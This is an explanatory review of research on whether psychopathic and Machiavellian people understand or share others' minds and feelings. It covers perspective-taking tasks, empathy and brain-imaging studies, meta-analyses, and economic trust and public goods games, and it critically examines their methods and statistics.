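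Santos, who worked on the prison study, also co-wrote one of these comparisons, *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos, 2018). In it, 49 adults marked on a number line how many squares they could see in a picture. When a man in the picture faced only some of the squares, their marks shifted towards the smaller number he faced. The marks shifted about as far when an arrow pointed at the same squares. The data favoured no difference between the man and the arrow over some difference by about six to one.

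Marshall and colleagues point out that equal effects could still have different causes. People might follow an arrow's direction but take a man's perspective. To test this, researchers keep the avatar facing the dots but block his view with a wall or opaque goggles. The interference should remain if only direction matters and vanish if his viewpoint matters. Some teams have found that it remains, and others that it vanishes.

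Marshall and colleagues tested 34 adults with the goggles. Response times showed no altercentric interference, even when the avatar's eyes were uncovered. On average, people took 848 milliseconds to report their own view when the avatar's differed and 850 when it agreed. These ordinary adults therefore also lacked the delay whose absence is supposed to distinguish psychopathic prisoners. The error counts gave more support to perspective-taking. When the avatar's view differed, average errors rose from 0.57 to 1.23 if he wore no goggles and from 0.80 to 1.83 if he wore clear ones, but only from 1.26 to 1.37 if he wore opaque ones.

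O'Grady, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective-taking is spontaneous but not automatic*, traced much of the disagreement to the instructions. When participants judge the avatar's view on some trials and their own on others, interference tends to depend on whether the avatar can see the dots. When they judge only their own view but the instructions mention the avatar's, interference tends to depend on which way the avatar faces. When nothing draws attention to the avatar or his viewpoint, the interference disappears. After five experiments of their own, they concluded that people compute another's view quickly and involuntarily, but only when something has made that view relevant. They compare this with focusing the eyes, which happens without a decision but only where attention requires it, unlike seeing in colour, which happens all the time.

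The prisoners judged both views, so on this account the task did measure perspective-taking. But it did not measure spontaneous perspective-taking, because many trials required the men to adopt the avatar's view. Most people kept considering that view on trials where it was useless, while the psychopathic men seem to have dropped it as soon as the prompt was YOU. This is a narrower finding than a general failure to think about others, though it fits what Baskin-Sommers said about goals.

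Gardner and Thorn's more recent experiments cast doubt on even the narrower finding. They reversed the last two steps of the trial, so that participants saw the room first and the digit afterwards. Participants then answered while looking at a number in the middle of the screen, with no avatar to draw their attention sideways. If the avatar's view interfered with their own, that interference should already have occurred. In the first experiment, with 77 adults, the altercentric delay was only about 15 milliseconds. Later experiments compared the new order with the old one and avatars with arrows, and Gardner and Thorn concluded that shifts of attention explain the response times in the original task. Drayton and colleagues' result is a difference in response times, and Gardner and Thorn name psychopathy among the conditions for which they question the method.

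People still made more mistakes about their own view when the avatar's differed, and the measures against attention shifts did not change this. But the extra mistakes appeared only when people had to switch between the two views during the task, and Gardner and Thorn attribute them to the general effort of keeping two sets of instructions apart. O'Grady and colleagues could reply that switching is what makes the avatar's view relevant, so the error results do not settle the argument.

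### A psychopathic style of attention

A second rival explanation comes from research on psychopathy itself. Some psychologists hold that psychopathic people have unusually narrow attention, so once they are working on a task, they fail to process anything irrelevant to it, social or not. Garofalo and colleagues explain that, on this theory, an arrow, like the avatar, should distract psychopathic people less than it distracts others. The theory would also explain why the prisoners could take the avatar's view when asked, because the request made it relevant.

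The normal egocentric interference is not necessarily evidence against this theory. When the men judged the avatar's view, their own irrelevant view slowed them as usual, but they could not easily ignore it because they had to look at the dots to answer. The avatar was easier to disregard when they only had to count all the dots in the room.

Direct tests of whether psychopathic people follow other people's gaze have given mixed results. Dawel and colleagues found in 2015 that adults with more callous-unemotional traits were less responsive to the direction of both eyes and arrows, as the attention theory predicts. Garofalo and colleagues then showed 65 men from a university and the surrounding community a face that looked straight ahead and then glanced to one side. A target appeared on the left or right, and the men had to say which. Psychopathic traits did not significantly affect how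 strongly a glance or an arrow drew their attention. This is some evidence against the idea that psychopathic people fail to follow gaze, but the men were not offenders, and one of the two callousness scales had a reliability of only 0.48, well below the usual minimum of 0.70.

A lack of altercentric interference is not unique to psychopathy. *The effect of avatar identity on spontaneous perspective-taking in patients with schizophrenia* compared 65 patients with 65 healthy people. When nothing cued them to the avatar's view, the healthy group showed interference and the patients did not. With cues, the patients' response times showed it too. The psychopathic prisoners, unlike these patients, showed little interference even in a task that repeatedly asked for the avatar's view. Still, a lack of interference alone does not indicate callousness.

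### No direct replication

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the prison experiment in a psychopathic sample. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* (Jones and Waller, 2020) described an extension in which 440 adults recruited online saw either an arrow or an avatar of their own race and gender. Jones and Waller predicted that people with more psychopathic traits would be less distracted by the avatar but no less distracted by the arrow. No journal article seems to have followed. The closest later work with offenders, *EEG correlates of egocentric and altercentric biases in forensic cases*, concerns borderline personality rather than psychopathy.

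The idea that psychopathic men can mindread but seldom bother therefore rests heavily on one experiment with a disputed measure. To test it properly, researchers would need to give psychopathic and other prisoners three versions of the same task, one with an arrow, one with an avatar in clear goggles and one with an avatar in opaque goggles. If the psychopathic men were less distracted than the other prisoners in all three, narrow attention would be the better explanation. If the two groups differed only when the avatar could see the dots, Drayton and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

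## Knowing what others feel without sharing it

Some people hurt others while paying close attention to them. The usual explanation is that they know what the victim feels but do not feel it themselves. On this view, psychopathic people have normal mindreading but little affective empathy. Psychologists have tested this by measuring both in the same people.

### Callous boys and autistic boys

*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies, meaning teachers rated them high on both conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits. Another 23 had conduct problems without the callousness, 21 were autistic, and 31 were a comparison group.

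The comparison with autistic boys was necessary to check whether the test of feeling was harder than the test of mindreading. A difference in difficulty could explain why callous boys do badly on the first and well on the second, but not why autistic boys would show the opposite pattern.

The researchers measured concern for others with eight stories in which the boy himself attacks another boy, either because he was provoked or because he wants something. Each boy rated how much he would care about various consequences. In the attacks for gain, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than comparison boys about making the victim feel bad, and more about being the boss. In a separate task, they expected to feel less fear in frightening situations, with an average of 2.3 against 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4. They expected less guilt too, but that difference was not significant.

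The autistic boys showed about as much concern for victims as the comparison boys did. In these tasks, participants were told how the other person felt, so they didn't have to work it out.

To test mindreading, Jones and colleagues told participants a story about a boy who hides chocolate in his bag without knowing that a girl is watching through the window. Participants had to say where the boy thinks she will look. Every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks, but the autistic boys averaged 13.2 out of 14, so the task was too easy to reveal much.

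The harder test used animated triangles that seem to trick or coax each other. The researchers scored the boys' descriptions out of 20 for how far they referred to intentions. Comparison boys averaged 13.8, boys with psychopathic tendencies 12.3 and autistic boys 11.2. Only the gap between the comparison boys and the autistic boys was significant, and Jones and colleagues concluded that boys with psychopathic tendencies are good at knowing what someone else is thinking. Yet these boys scored about 0.6 of a standard deviation below the comparison boys, and their average was closer to that of the autistic boys. Their lower average IQ (87 against 100) may explain some of this, but the result is still weak evidence that their mindreading was normal.

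Jones and colleagues also concluded that the lack of concern was specific to callous boys, because boys who had only conduct problems did not differ significantly from the comparison group. But the researchers reported no significant difference between the two groups with conduct problems either. The boys with only conduct problems averaged 2.5 on fear, for example, which was between the averages for the callous boys and the comparison boys. The callous boys also had worse conduct problems, so callousness may not be the only cause of their lack of concern.

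### Sharing an emotion in a photograph

Caring whether a victim feels bad is different from feeling bad with him. Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013) came closer to measuring shared emotion in *Dissecting empathy*. They showed 110 healthy adults photographs of people who looked sad, afraid, angry, happy or neutral. Participants rated their own feelings by choosing from nine drawn figures, ranging from smiling to sad. They also described the animated triangles and filled in questionnaires about psychopathic and autistic traits.

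| | Sharing emotion | Perspective-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | −0.258 | −0.046 |
| Autistic traits | −0.102 | −0.209 |

People with more psychopathic traits reported weaker emotional reactions to the faces, but they described the triangles about as well as other people did. People with more autistic traits described the triangles less well, but their emotional reactions to the faces were no weaker than other people's. The link between psychopathic traits and weaker emotional reactions remained after the researchers adjusted for IQ and for difficulty in identifying one's own feelings.

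Two correlations may not differ even if one is significant and the other is not. A standard test for comparing correlations within one sample gives a p-value of about 0.04 for psychopathic traits, which is some evidence that they relate more strongly to sharing others' feelings than to perspective-taking. For autistic traits the p-value is about 0.3, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the correlation between psychopathic traits and perspective-taking runs from about −0.23 to 0.14, which includes the slight impairment that Song and colleagues found when they combined many studies.

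Psychopathic traits also accounted for only about 7% of the variation in sharing, and the measure of sharing is crude. A scale from happy to sad cannot show whether a frightened face made anyone afraid, and someone who feels unhappy on seeing an angry face may be reacting to a threat without sharing the anger. Participants could also have reported what they thought they should feel. People who do not mind seeming cold may be less likely to do so, which would produce the same correlation even if everyone felt the same.

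### Watching hands in a brain scanner

Brain imaging seems to offer a way round this problem because it does not rely on people's descriptions of their feelings. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which rise and fall with the activity of nearby brain cells. Some brain regions respond both when a person is hurt and when that person sees somebody else hurt. Researchers often treat this overlap as a sign that the observer shares the experience.

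Harma Meffert and colleagues studied offenders with psychopathy in three stages, described in the University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013). Without particular instructions, participants first watched films of one person's hand touching another's in an affectionate, rejecting, painful or neutral way. They then watched the films again and tried to empathise with the people in them. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, to locate the brain regions that process such contact.

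During the first viewing, the psychopathic offenders showed weaker responses than a control group in brain regions involved in movement, emotion and touch. When they tried to empathise, the difference nearly disappeared. In *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, Keysers and Gazzola, two of Meffert's colleagues, used this result to distinguish the ability to empathise from the inclination to do so. Drayton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about taking another's viewpoint, but this distinction concerns sharing another's experience.

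Everyone first watched the films without instructions, so by the second viewing the films were familiar and the instructions were new. If the control group's responses faded with repetition, that could partly explain why the gap between the groups narrowed. A group that watched the films twice without instructions would show how much repetition matters.

### Imagining your own pain and someone else's

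In the same year, Decety, Chen and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013). They scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 scored at least 30 on the psychopathy checklist and 40 scored 20 or less. The men saw photographs of hands and feet in everyday situations, some painful (a finger caught in a door) and some harmless (a hand on a drawer handle). Before each block of pictures, they read either "Imagine that these situations are happening to you" or the same sentence ending in "to someone else".

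When the highly psychopathic men imagined their own pain, the brain regions usually active in studies of empathy for pain responded strongly. The anterior insula, which helps register the state of the body and pick out important events, responded more strongly than it did in the low scorers. The amygdala responded in all the groups.

When the men imagined someone else's pain, the highly psychopathic men instead had weaker responses in the insula and several other regions. Men with stronger interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy (Factor 1) tended to have weaker responses in the insula (r = −0.272) and the amygdala (r = −0.258). All of these men were prisoners, so imprisonment alone cannot explain the differences between them.

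The ventral striatum, which becomes active when people expect a reward, responded more strongly in the psychopathic men than in the low scorers. Decety and colleagues suggest that the psychopathic men may have found the idea of another person's pain pleasurable. If so, some of them would not only lack affective empathy but also find an incentive in the victim's suffering.

### Do the two studies conflict?

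Psychopathic men responded almost normally when they tried to empathise in Meffert's study, but not when they imagined another person in pain in Decety's. The different instructions may explain this. Meffert's participants were trying to share someone's feelings, whereas Decety's only had to imagine an accident happening to someone else, such as a finger caught in a door, which they could do without feeling anything.

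Meffert's participants may also have tried to empathise by imagining themselves in the scene. Yandell's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* describes the task as imagining oneself in another person's situation. If the offenders did this, their near-normal responses are consistent with the strong responses of Decety's prisoners when they imagined their own pain. Psychopathic people might then be able to react to another person's situation by imagining it as their own, but still react weakly when they imagine it happening to someone else.

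Meffert and colleagues compared watching freely with trying to empathise. Decety and colleagues had no free-viewing condition, so nobody knows whether imagining another's pain raised the psychopathic men's responses from an even lower level. The films also showed one person deliberately touching another, while the photographs mostly showed accidents. To settle the matter, researchers would have to show the same prisoners the same pictures under all the instructions, in varying order.

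In *Neural responses to others' pain vary with psychopathic traits*, Seara-Cardoso, Viding and colleagues (2015) studied healthy men outside prison. Men with more interpersonal and emotional psychopathic traits had weaker neural responses to others' pain, while those with more impulsive and antisocial traits had stronger responses. In Decety's prisoners, by contrast, both sets of traits were associated with a weaker insula response to another's pain. A total psychopathy score can therefore hide opposite tendencies, at least in the general population.

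### Why a brain response is not a feeling

Both teams infer what people feel from which brain regions respond, and that inference is weak if the same regions respond for other reasons. Decety and colleagues acknowledge that the regions active during pain are not specific to it. These regions respond to many striking events, whichever sense people notice them with.

Suppose a brain region responds in 90% of cases when people share someone's pain, and in 50% of cases when they only pay close attention. If sharing and mere attention were equally likely beforehand, seeing a response would raise the probability of sharing from 50% to only about 64%. The offenders who tried to empathise had a reason to pay closer attention to the films, and this could have increased their responses without making them feel anything for the people on screen.

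People can also show activity in the ventral striatum without enjoying what they see, so the suggestion that psychopathic prisoners take pleasure in others' pain needs support from what the prisoners report or choose. Decety and colleagues asked the men after the scan whether they had followed the instructions, but based their conclusions about emotion on the brain responses.

A person's brain may also register another person's injury without the observer being emotionally moved. Decety and colleagues cite a study of young offenders with psychopathic traits who watched people being injured. Electrical recordings showed a stronger than usual response in the brain system that handles movement and touch, but a weaker early response that the researchers associated with emotional arousal.

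These uncertainties matter for treatment. The University of Groningen suggests that therapists might help psychopathic patients to deliberately use the capacity for empathy they already have. Decety and colleagues propose starting with how the patient reacts to imagining himself in pain. Jones and colleagues warn that exercises meant to induce empathy may be unsuitable for boys who cannot feel for others, and that teaching such boys to recognise emotions might only make them better manipulators. None of these studies tested whether anyone behaved better after trying to empathise. Keysers and Gazzola argue that making sacrifices to help others probably depends more on the inclination to empathise than on the ability. If so, a patient who empathises only during therapy sessions would gain little from it.

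### Psychopathic people and other antisocial people

The largest body of evidence on the difference between knowing what others feel and sharing it comes from *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 477 records with 142,692 participants. Campos and colleagues separated studies of antisocial groups from studies of people high in psychopathy and expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative value means less empathy than in the comparison group.

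| | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial groups | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| People high in psychopathy | −0.22 | −0.40 |

Antisocial groups had more trouble understanding other people than sharing their feelings. If we randomly pair people from an antisocial group with people from a comparison group, the comparison person will have higher cognitive empathy in about 62% of pairs, but higher affective empathy in only about 53%. Many people who break rules or lash out may therefore notice or understand distress less often, but react fairly normally when they do notice it.

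A smaller study fits this pattern. *Empathic competencies in violent offenders* (Seidel, Pfabigan and colleagues, 2013) compared 30 violent offenders with 30 other men on recognising emotions, taking perspectives and responding emotionally. The offenders were less accurate only at recognising emotions.

People high in psychopathy differed most in affective empathy, as the usual explanation predicts, but their cognitive empathy was also lower. The cognitive gap of 0.22 is close to the quarter of a standard deviation implied by Song and colleagues' analysis of mindreading tasks. The average psychopathic person can thus fairly be described as sharing others' feelings clearly less than most people do and understanding them slightly less.

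The contrast is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. An earlier version of *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, which covered 431 records, reported that the split was not clear in correlational analyses. The categories also overlap. Campos and colleagues explain that a person can qualify as psychopathic on the checklist mainly through impulsive and antisocial behaviour, with fairly low scores for manipulation and callousness. Some samples of "psychopaths" may therefore include many people whose main difficulty is understanding others.

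### Which traits go with which deficit

Campos and colleagues found that callousness and shallow emotion correlated negatively with affective empathy (−0.34 to −0.46) and, less strongly, with cognitive empathy (about −0.26). Harmful interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness, had correlations of −0.25 with affective empathy and −0.16 with cognitive empathy. So on average, people with the traits most closely tied to exploitation understood others slightly worse. Boldness, which combines fearlessness and social confidence, was practically unrelated to cognitive empathy (0.03).

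The 2026 study that Petrova reported, *On the relationship between psychopathic traits and cognitive empathy, affective empathy, and empathic concern*, also separates sharing feelings from caring about people. Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards of the Australian National University published it in *Personality and Individual Differences*. They gave questionnaires to 300 students and other volunteers, whose average age was about 20. For each psychopathic trait, they estimated how much each kind of empathy contributed after accounting for the other kinds.

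| Trait | Kind of empathy uniquely associated with it |
|---|---|
| Egocentricity | Less empathic concern |
| Callousness | Less affective empathy and less empathic concern |
| Antisociality | Less cognitive empathy |

The link between antisociality and poor understanding agrees with what Campos and colleagues found for antisocial groups. Egocentric people are more interesting for a theory of exploitation because they report understanding other people's feelings, and catching them, about as readily as less egocentric people do, but caring less about how those people fare.

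Empathy scores accounted for 58% of the variation in callousness but only 8% of the variation in antisociality. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because questionnaires on callousness and empathy both largely measure concern for other people's feelings, so their scores are bound to correlate. The result for antisociality is limited because self-rated cognitive empathy barely predicts performance on tasks. Antisocial people may be reporting that they do not try to see others' viewpoints, rather than that they cannot.

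### How cleanly knowing and feeling come apart

Many people understand others' feelings well without sharing them much, although the two tend to go together. In Lockwood and colleagues' sample, people who shared emotions more also tended to be better at perspective-taking (r = 0.40). If both scores follow a bell curve, this correlation implies that about 37% of people who are below average at sharing are above average at perspective-taking, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Measurement error usually makes correlations look weaker than they are, so the true share may be somewhat below 37%.

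Knowing what others feel and sharing it are probably connected to some extent, because a person has to notice distress before sharing it. Jones and colleagues cite several studies in which children with psychopathic tendencies had trouble recognising frightened and sad expressions. If psychopathic people also pay less attention to others unless they have a goal, they will notice fewer feelings to respond to.

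Sharing other people's feelings may also help in recognising them. People can use their own reaction as a clue, as when someone begins to feel uneasy at a dinner and realises that the host is upset. Someone without such reactions would have to work out the host's mood from facial expressions and remarks, which may be enough in simple cases but fail in harder ones. In a study described by Chang and colleagues, psychopathic adults could tell from a cartoon which object a character loved, but struggled to judge whether a character loved the same object as another character. This fits the idea, but the extra difficulty could equally come from having to keep track of two minds, since the harder question demanded more reasoning as well as more emotional understanding.

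Many kinds of exploitation require only a rough understanding of what the victim feels. A man who threatens to leave his partner whenever she sees her friends needs to know that she is afraid of losing him, and he can learn that from what happened the last time he made the threat. Sharing her fear would tell him little more and might make him stop.

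## Machiavellian people on mindreading tests and in money games

Christie and Geis's Mach-IV questionnaire identifies people who approve of flattery and deceit and expect the worst of others. According to *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, it seems natural to assume that such people read minds easily and use this skill to manipulate others. Researchers can test this assumption on ordinary students rather than prisoners, because students' Mach-IV scores vary widely. They have also watched high and low scorers play games for real money, so the evidence includes how people treat each other as well as what they say about themselves.

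### No general advantage

An early study, *Adult theory of mind, cooperation, Machiavellianism* (Paal and Bereczkei, 2007), found no significant correlation between Machiavellianism and mindreading. Machiavellian people had much weaker cooperative skills, and mindreading was linked to a tendency to cooperate. These two findings do not imply that Machiavellian people are poor mindreaders. Machiavellianism and mindreading can be unrelated even if, for example, Machiavellianism correlates at −0.6 with cooperation and cooperation correlates at 0.3 with mindreading.

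*Mind-reading and manipulation* (Lyons, Caldwell and Shultz, 2010) found that more Machiavellian people did worse on mindreading tests. *Behind the Mask of Manipulation*, Szabó's 2020 doctoral dissertation at the University of Pécs in Hungary, lists this study among those that found no positive link. It also lists a 2010 study by Ali and Chamorro-Premuzic, who looked for mindreading deficits in Machiavellianism and in psychopathic traits among people outside prison.

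The broadest evidence comes from questionnaires. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies of the Dark Triad and empathy, with 5,328 participants in total. Ten of the studies measured the correlation between Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy. It was negative in all ten, with an average of −0.089 (95% interval −0.145 to −0.032). This means that if we picked one person at random from the more Machiavellian half of a group and one from the less Machiavellian half, the less Machiavellian person would report more cognitive empathy about 54% of the time. For affective empathy, the correlation was −0.291 and the corresponding figure was about 63%.

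These are self-ratings, so the first figure is not enough to conclude that Machiavellian people are slightly worse at mindreading. But the questionnaires also provide no evidence of a hidden talent, and together with the tests they make a large general advantage unlikely.

Machiavellian people do not seem to make up for this with intelligence. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relation between intelligence and any of the three traits.

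### Stories about manipulation

Szabó suspected that the usual tests involve the wrong kind of situation. Someone who is good at spotting a swindle may be no better than others at explaining a white lie or naming the expression in a pair of eyes. The Conflict Stories Task, described in Szabó's dissertation, therefore uses recorded dialogues about quarrels and deception. The narrator never mentions what anyone thinks or feels.

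In one story, Andrea has damaged her mother's car. She threatens and accuses her mother, and later feels relieved. Listeners have to decide whether she is relieved because her mother did not punish her severely or because her mother never realised what had happened to the car. Other questions are about what one character thinks another character knows, such as whether John thought that Penny knew what Sheila wanted to do. Separate questions test listeners' memory of the facts.

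Szabó reports three experiments with this task, one on 123 students in Hungary and two on 334 and 193 students in the United States. None of the Dark Triad traits correlated significantly with the Hungarian students' scores. A relation appeared only when Szabó estimated the effect of each trait with the others held constant. In the table, a positive coefficient means that people higher in the trait did better. Psychopathy here means its callous and manipulative side, without the impulsive side.

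| Trait | Hungary, 123 students | United States, 334 students |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Narcissism | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Psychopathy | −0.34 | −0.13 |

Only one of the two Machiavellianism results adjusts for callousness. The unadjusted correlation describes the typical high scorer, who in Hungary did not read these stories well. The adjusted coefficient compares people who are equally callous but differ in Machiavellianism, and the more Machiavellian of them did better. Many high scorers are also callous, which could cancel out this advantage.

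In the first American experiment, even the adjusted coefficient was close to zero. The published coefficients for the second American experiment are identical to those for the first, including the p-value of 0.405 for Machiavellianism. Two different samples would almost never produce identical results, so this is probably a copying error.

The better evidence for a Machiavellian advantage comes from students who remembered the stories well. In the first American experiment, more Machiavellian students in this group tended to be better at mindreading, though not significantly (p = 0.08). Among students who remembered the stories poorly, higher Machiavellianism went with worse mindreading. Szabó preregistered the second American experiment and found the same pattern. Of the three traits, only Machiavellianism, not narcissism or psychopathy, was linked to better mindreading in students who remembered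 the facts well. Perhaps Machiavellian people follow a deception well if they pay attention to it.

They might also get the answers right by being cynical. Szabó asked listeners some questions with no single correct answer, such as whether Andrea accused her mother to get a milder punishment or to get more attention. In two earlier samples totalling 591 students, people who preferred the suspicious answers did better on the questions about characters' minds. The correlation was 0.43 for the easier stories about manipulation and 0.26 for the harder ones. Szabó suggests that cynical people recognise selfish intentions more readily. But a listener who suspects everyone will also suspect the right person when somebody really is plotting. Stories in which an innocent character looks guilty would test whether cynical listeners can tell guilty characters from innocent ones.

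### Thinking about minds without being asked

Even an average mindreader could gain an advantage by thinking about other people's minds more often. In *Machiavellianism and Spontaneous Mentalization*, Esperger and Bereczkei (2012) studied spontaneous mentalization, the effort people make in social life to explore what others think and intend, whether or not their guesses are right. People with higher Machiavellianism scores made more of this effort.

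Psychopathic prisoners, by contrast, seemed to disregard another person's viewpoint in the dot task unless the prompt asked for it. This suggests that Machiavellian people have a stronger propensity to mindread, but the two studies measured very different things: whether people wonder what someone intends, and whether they register how many dots he can see. Nobody appears to have compared Machiavellian people and psychopathic offenders on the same task.

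The difference might also lie in their goals. If psychopathic men think about other minds only when they want something, a Machiavellian person may do the same but want something more often. Someone who sees every colleague as a possible ally, rival or dupe always has a reason to wonder what they are thinking. He may still guess wrong, for instance by suspecting plots where there are none, so a strong propensity to mindread is compatible with the unremarkable test scores.

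Brain imaging has not settled the matter. *Theory of mind and empathic explanations of Machiavellianism* describes two studies. In the first, five brain regions involved in mindreading responded more weakly in people who were more Machiavellian, and the researchers concluded that such people are less skilled at it. But a weaker response could also mean they tried less hard or found the task easy. In the second, regions including the insula responded more strongly in more Machiavellian people, and the researchers concluded that these people resonate more readily with others' emotions. The questionnaires that Shukla and Upadhyay combined suggest the opposite.

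### Returning less in a trust game

In a trust game, one player can send money to a stranger, the experimenter multiplies it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. In *The Dark Side of Personality*, Engelmann, Schmid and colleagues (2018) used a version in which an investor and a trustee each start with 20 Swiss francs. The investor can keep all 20 or send 10, which the experimenters triple. The trustee then has 50 francs and can return any part of it in multiples of five. In some rounds the investor can also pay to punish the trustee, who loses five francs for every franc the investor spends.

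| What the players do | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Investor sends nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Investor sends 10, trustee returns 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Investor sends 10, trustee returns nothing | 10 | 50 |
| As above, and investor spends 10 on punishment | 0 | 0 |

If the investor cannot punish, a trustee who cares only about money will return nothing. An investor who expects this will send nothing, and both will finish with 20 francs when they could have had 30.

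In 2002 Gunnthorsdottir, McCabe and Smith compared high and low scorers on the Mach-IV in a trust game. The two groups made similar offers as investors, but as trustees the high scorers were less likely to give anything back. In *Machiavellian Individuals' Reciprocation Tend to Be Smaller in a Trust Game* (2018), Szijjártó, Kocsor and Bereczkei tried to repeat the result and find out who earned more. Each student started with 1,000 forints, about four dollars, and the experimenters doubled whatever the investor sent. Everyone played one round in each role against a supposed stranger who was actually the experimenter.

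| Average in forints | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Sent as investor | 532 | 547 |
| Returned as trustee | 427 | 514 |
| Total earnings | 2,928 | 2,755 |

The high scorers trusted about as much, but they returned about 17% less and earned about 6% more, and both of these differences were statistically significant. The number of students is 80 in the abstract and 116 in the methods section, but the published p-values for the correlations fit 116.

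The "high" scorers were not extreme. Szijjártó and colleagues put anyone above 103 in this group, although by the standard they attribute to Christie and Geis, scores from 80 to 120 are average. Some of the exploiters therefore had fairly ordinary attitudes. They also exploited their partners only mildly, returning on average more than 400 forints to a stranger who could not retaliate.

Both groups knew that the partner could not retaliate and that whatever money they kept was theirs. The high scorers earned more because they were more willing to keep it, which did not require any insight.

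It is harder to explain why high scorers on Machiavellianism trusted as much as low scorers in Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues' study, since a cynic should expect a stranger to keep the money. Some researchers have suggested, based on this result, that Machiavellian people like taking risks. Szijjártó and colleagues found no link between Machiavellianism and impulsive sensation seeking, which counts against this explanation. The result was also different in at least one other trust game, where high scorers trusted less than low scorers but were no less trustworthy.

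### Sharing when someone can punish

Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues (2007), in *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance*, tested what happens when selfishness becomes costly. Male students divided 100 units of money between themselves and an anonymous partner while lying in a brain scanner. In some rounds the partner had to accept whatever he got. In others he could respond to an unfair split by taking away some or all of the student's money. (The magazine Scientific American gives the number of students as 23 in one article and 24 in another.)

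According to Scientific American's *Why the Brain Follows the Rules*, the students gave away less than 10% of the money on average when the partner could not punish them, and close to half when he could. Students who scored high on Machiavellianism gave less than the others when there was no threat of punishment and were the best at avoiding punishment when there was, so they earned the most overall. They also had stronger activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that the researchers link to judging the threat of punishment.

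Ernst Fehr, who led the research, told Scientific American's *Crime and Punishment* that these were socially intelligent, selfish people with a fine sense of when they might be punished. Their behaviour fits "selfish" better than "socially intelligent". The students learned before each round whether their partner could punish them, so they did not have to sense the threat. They only had to judge how large a gift would satisfy him, and half is an easy guess. The sample is also small. With 23 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant, so a study this size tends to detect only correlations that are large or look large by chance.

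Engelmann and colleagues tested the same idea on 179 people, deriving several personality profiles from their answers to a long series of questionnaires. One profile, which they call antisocial, combines high Machiavellianism with low empathy, trustworthiness and agreeableness. When punishment was impossible, investors who fitted this profile trusted less than others, and trustees who fitted it returned less. When punishment was possible, both groups raised their amounts sharply, more than people with any other profile did. Because the profile includes other traits, the result cannot be attributed to Machiavellianism alone, but it comes from a larger sample and extends the pattern to a different game.

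The investors were the ones who could punish, so they had no punishment to fear, yet they sent money more readily. They seem to have expected the threat to make their partners return money. Engelmann and colleagues explain this as self-projection, in which people predict others' behaviour by assuming that others are like themselves. Someone who would return money only under threat as a trustee may assume, as an investor, that everyone else is the same.

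Trustees who returned more under threat of punishment must have understood that people will pay to get even. Punishing a trustee costs the investor money and brings him none back, and because the players changed partners after every round, he could not benefit later from teaching the trustee a lesson. If everyone cared only about money, nobody would punish and the threat would be empty, so pure cynicism cannot fully explain the trustees' choices. Knowing that people will punish at a loss is real knowledge of other minds, but most adults have it.

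### Exploiting people without superior mindreading

Some researchers see a contradiction between poor mindreading and success at exploiting others. Bereczkei, Deak and colleagues (2013), in *Neural correlates of Machiavellian strategies in a social dilemma task*, wrote that Machiavellian people typically do very well in social dilemmas despite their deficits in mindreading. *Elmeolvasás és machiavellizmus* ("Mindreading and Machiavellianism"), a Hungarian paper, likewise contrasts their weak test results with their success at deceiving others. These findings are compatible if exploiting people depends mainly on things other than mindreading.

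One of these is attention to incentives. In Spitzer and colleagues' game, a player could decide how much to give by asking whether the partner could punish him, without forming an impression of the partner's character. Similarly, outside the laboratory, a landlord who wants to keep a deposit can ask whether the tenant is about to leave the country. If she is, she will probably not sue, whatever she thinks of him.

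According to *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact*, people who scored high on Machiavellianism earned more than low scorers in a public goods game by continuously monitoring their opponents and adjusting their own moves. In this kind of game, players put money into a common pool, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. If there are four players and the experimenter doubles the pool, a player who puts in 10 units gets only five of them back, while each of the others gains five. A selfish player therefore earns the most by keeping their own money while everyone else pays in.

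He can get this outcome by following a simple rule of thumb. He pays in enough at the start to keep the others contributing, reduces his share while they continue, and raises it again if they begin to cut back. He needs a good memory and some patience, but he doesn't need to understand why anyone contributes. A player who did understand the others' motives might do better still, particularly in predicting who will stop first. We cannot tell from the earnings alone which method a successful player used.

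Where many people are selfish, a cynic can predict what they will do without reading their minds, so his success is little evidence of insight. Suppose that 70% of the sellers in a used-car market would conceal a fault. A buyer who assumes they all would is right about 70% of them, while a buyer who judges each seller separately might be right about only 65%. If only 30% of sellers were dishonest, the cynic would be wrong about most of them and would miss many good cars.

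Finally, an exploiter has options that other people rule out. Suppose two antique dealers both realise that a widow does not know what her clock is worth. One tells her, and the other offers her a tenth of its value. They have read her mind equally well and would score the same on a mindreading test, but if her family find out, they may well call the second dealer cunning. If he had the weaker affective empathy that Shukla and Upadhyay found in Machiavellian people, he would feel less of her loss, which would make his choice easier.

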